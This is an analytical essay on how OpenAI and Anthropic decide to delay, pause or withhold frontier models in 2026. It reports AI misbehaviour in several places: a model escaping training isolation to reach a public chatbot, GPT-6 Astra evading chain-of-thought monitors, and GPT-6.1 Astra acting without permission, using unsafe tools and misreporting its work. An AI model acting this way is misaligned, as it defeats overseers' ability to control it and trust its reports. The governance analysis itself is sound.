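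These questions may be more useful to the committee than its formal requests. The committee may have to argue that the danger justifies a delay, but the company has to supply missing data when asked, as the maker of thalidomide had to do for Frances Kelsey. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests that in practice the company holds some models for the committee's review, although under the written rules a release can go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

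The public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. Two one-day delays would matter far less than two three-month delays. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, or that the committee requests a delay only when it expects them to agree. Kolter had a reason to present the committee as effective, since Musk's side was arguing that OpenAI had neglected its mission. But the testimony was given under oath and described specific events that the other side could check, which makes it more reliable than a press release.

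The committee has few resources for its job. Fortune (2025) described it as a panel of four. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Kolter estimated about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Those employees produce the evidence that the committee reviews, and they work for the executives whose decisions it can reverse. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. Kolter was then still the only director who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the company's, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint another such director.

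### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what else could resume. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week training pause and the hold on the largest planned run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August.

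Apart from the breach, OpenAI had reason to slow down because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the company had already tightened its controls in June, when its models approached the top threshold for biology.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model but released it on 3 September, 27 days after disclosing the problem. During the slowdown, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model. Outsiders cannot calculate how long the release was delayed because OpenAI had not announced a date. The company decided both to slow down and to resume. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.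 OpenAI described the pause as its own decision and did not name anyone who had argued for or against it.

Anthropic faced similar questions but did not pause. It maintained that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, both companies were restricting or slowing some releases, but neither was stopping releases altogether.

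OpenAI also made pausing the default during training when teams cannot rule out a serious security breach. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

An incident on 20 September showed how hard such a rule is to follow. A model that was supposed to train offline got round its isolation and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI received an alert after 15 minutes and stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the half-hour limit applied to that alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. An automatic stop would have been faster but would also interrupt training for every false alarm.

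OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition sets no date and leaves OpenAI to judge when the safeguards are good enough. A group that wanted to extend the pause would have to convince others inside the company that they were not.

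### One model cleared and the next refused

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published evidence for and against the model. In one set of simulated hacking tasks, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

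OpenAI judged that the safeguards were sufficient overall. It had added monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools, but this protection is less certain because the model can sometimes evade monitors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement or safety overview who had approved the model or whether anyone had dissented.

Later evidence complicated the decision. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which details the tests, to warn that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, whereas OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Requiring another person to approve OpenAI's results would not have revealed this disagreement.

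On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but in internal tests it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and preventing it from giving up too easily.

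News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or refused to release it. NPR called the decision a delay, while Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had shelved the launch. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI refused to release that version but planned to train its underlying model further and use it for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

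The decision looks like a deliberate refusal, since OpenAI gave a date, a reason and a plan for fixing the fault. NPR reports that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns. No public account shows whether they could have blocked the launch themselves or whether leadership accepted their advice. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat faults of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, and that change may have helped.

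This model was relatively easy for OpenAI to refuse. Customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for less than a month, so they lost only the improvement. If a new model is worth ten times as much to customers as an upgrade, the same risk is ten times harder to justify for the upgrade. OpenAI also announced the refusal a day before its developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, when it could benefit from appearing careful. A refusal would be a harder test of the company's procedures if OpenAI had no recent model on sale and a competitor was ahead.

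OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced this fault by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

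GPT-6.1 had been refused partly because it misreported its work. OpenAI may have decided that leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misstating what the model did, or that the added instructions were enough. It may also have become more tolerant after losing a launch. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell these explanations apart.

### Releasing to fewer people

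In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems. It gave access to a consortium of technology companies that would use the model to test their defences, but did not release it to the public, according to StationLM's *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026). OpenAI similarly gave businesses access to Astra before the public. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking abilities.

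A restricted release can settle a dispute that would stay deadlocked if the only options were to release or not, as in the earlier trade of shorter testing for narrower access. Anthropic's decision may have been such a bargain between people who wanted customers and others who wanted caution, but there is no public evidence of one, and the company's executives may simply have agreed that this was the right audience.

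Withholding a model from customers also addresses only part of the risk. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the recent cases of models acting out of control arose in companies' internal evaluations, not through customers. OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 internally. If it continued, the refusal to release the model protected customers but left the risk inside the company largely unchanged.

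Governments can also narrow a release. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* describes a request about GPT-5.6 and growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review new models. Such a request could become a veto in practice, though not a formal one, if the company expected to lose contracts or face new restrictions by refusing.

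### Divided staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

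OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic as saying that it might hold a model back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. All three articles rely on the same Axios report, so they do not corroborate one another.

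These employees disagree with one another, and perhaps with their leaders, but the written rules give none of them a veto. If nobody makes a decision, a finished model stays inside the company and the next training run goes ahead. A long argument could therefore leave a company training ever stronger models and using them internally, even if few people would have chosen that. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

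Staff can gain a veto in practice if enough of them threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal right to choose the chief executive and dismissed Sam Altman, but they could not persuade the company's executives and employees that he should go. Most of the employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within days. Such a threat would be much weaker in 2026, because employees who disagree about whether to release models, keep them internal or stop training cannot easily make a common demand. Its strength would also depend on who joined in, since a company can replace a tenth of its staff but might not be able to replace the few people who know how to run its largest training jobs.

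### Whether any case was a stalemate

The table compares the decisions about which most is public.

| Decision | Who objected | Could they block it? | Default | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI advised against it | The joint board could, on paper | No test | None | Microsoft |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff | No | Launch on the planned date | None | OpenAI |
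| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers | No | Unclear | None | OpenAI |
| Meta's chatbot guidelines | Nobody known | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Several departments |
| Two models delayed by the SSC | SSC | Yes | Unclear | Undisclosed | SSC |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Nobody named | Unclear | Pause work that fails the new controls | 27 days from disclosure to release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers | Unclear | Launch in October | Version never released | OpenAI |
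| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nobody named | Unclear | Unclear | No public release at launch | Anthropic |

The India test was a bypass. Leadership overruled or discounted the objections to both versions of GPT-4o. The SSC's requests and the Astra slowdown were delays, and withholding GPT-6.1 was a refusal. Mythos was refused for public release but approved for a chosen group.

None of these cases is a clear stalemate. Showing one would require evidence of a specific proposal and of at least two people or groups who could each block it and failed to agree. The disputes that Axios described come closest, but the other outlets' accounts of its report identify neither the proposal nor the people who could block it. Both companies also released other models that November, so the disputes did not stop them from releasing models altogether.

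This fits the written rules, but it is weak evidence that stalemates are rare, because a company has no reason to announce that its executives cannot agree about a model outsiders have never heard of. If ten releases had stalled in this way and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that outsiders had heard of none.

### How the record is skewed

Companies choose which of their decisions to announce, and they have more reason to publicise a careful refusal than a quarrel or a missed review. OpenAI itself announced the pauses and the withholding of GPT-6.1. The account of the rushed GPT-4o tests came from anonymous employees, and *The New Yorker*'s investigation drew on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI.

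People who lost an argument have more reason to leak than people who won it. Suppose leadership accepts 70 safety objections and overrules 30. If the people who were overruled reveal six of those 30 cases and the company announces two of the 70, leadership will have overruled three quarters of the objections the public knows about, but only 30% of all objections. If those people stay quiet because they fear for their jobs or shares, the public record will greatly understate how often leadership overrules objections. The cases above therefore cannot show how often objections succeed.

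Delays in disclosure also affect comparisons between years. The known bypass dates from 2022, and the refusal and the longest pauses date from 2026. OpenAI may have become more careful, or later bypasses may not be public yet. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the India test and confirmed it only after *The New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026. If a bypass in 2026 took as long to come out, the public would learn of it in about 2030.

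Court cases can correct some of this bias, because lawyers can question people who would not otherwise leak or announce anything. This is how Kolter's two formal delays became public. But the lawyers were trying to establish whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, and their questions did not reveal which models were delayed, when or why.

OpenAI could fill part of the gap itself. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in the first report when and how the SSC delayed models, what the committee knew about earlier security incidents and what staff it has. For each delay, a useful entry would give the date the delay was requested, the evidence for it, the time until release and what changed in between. A company could publish these details after launch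 without revealing how to misuse the model.
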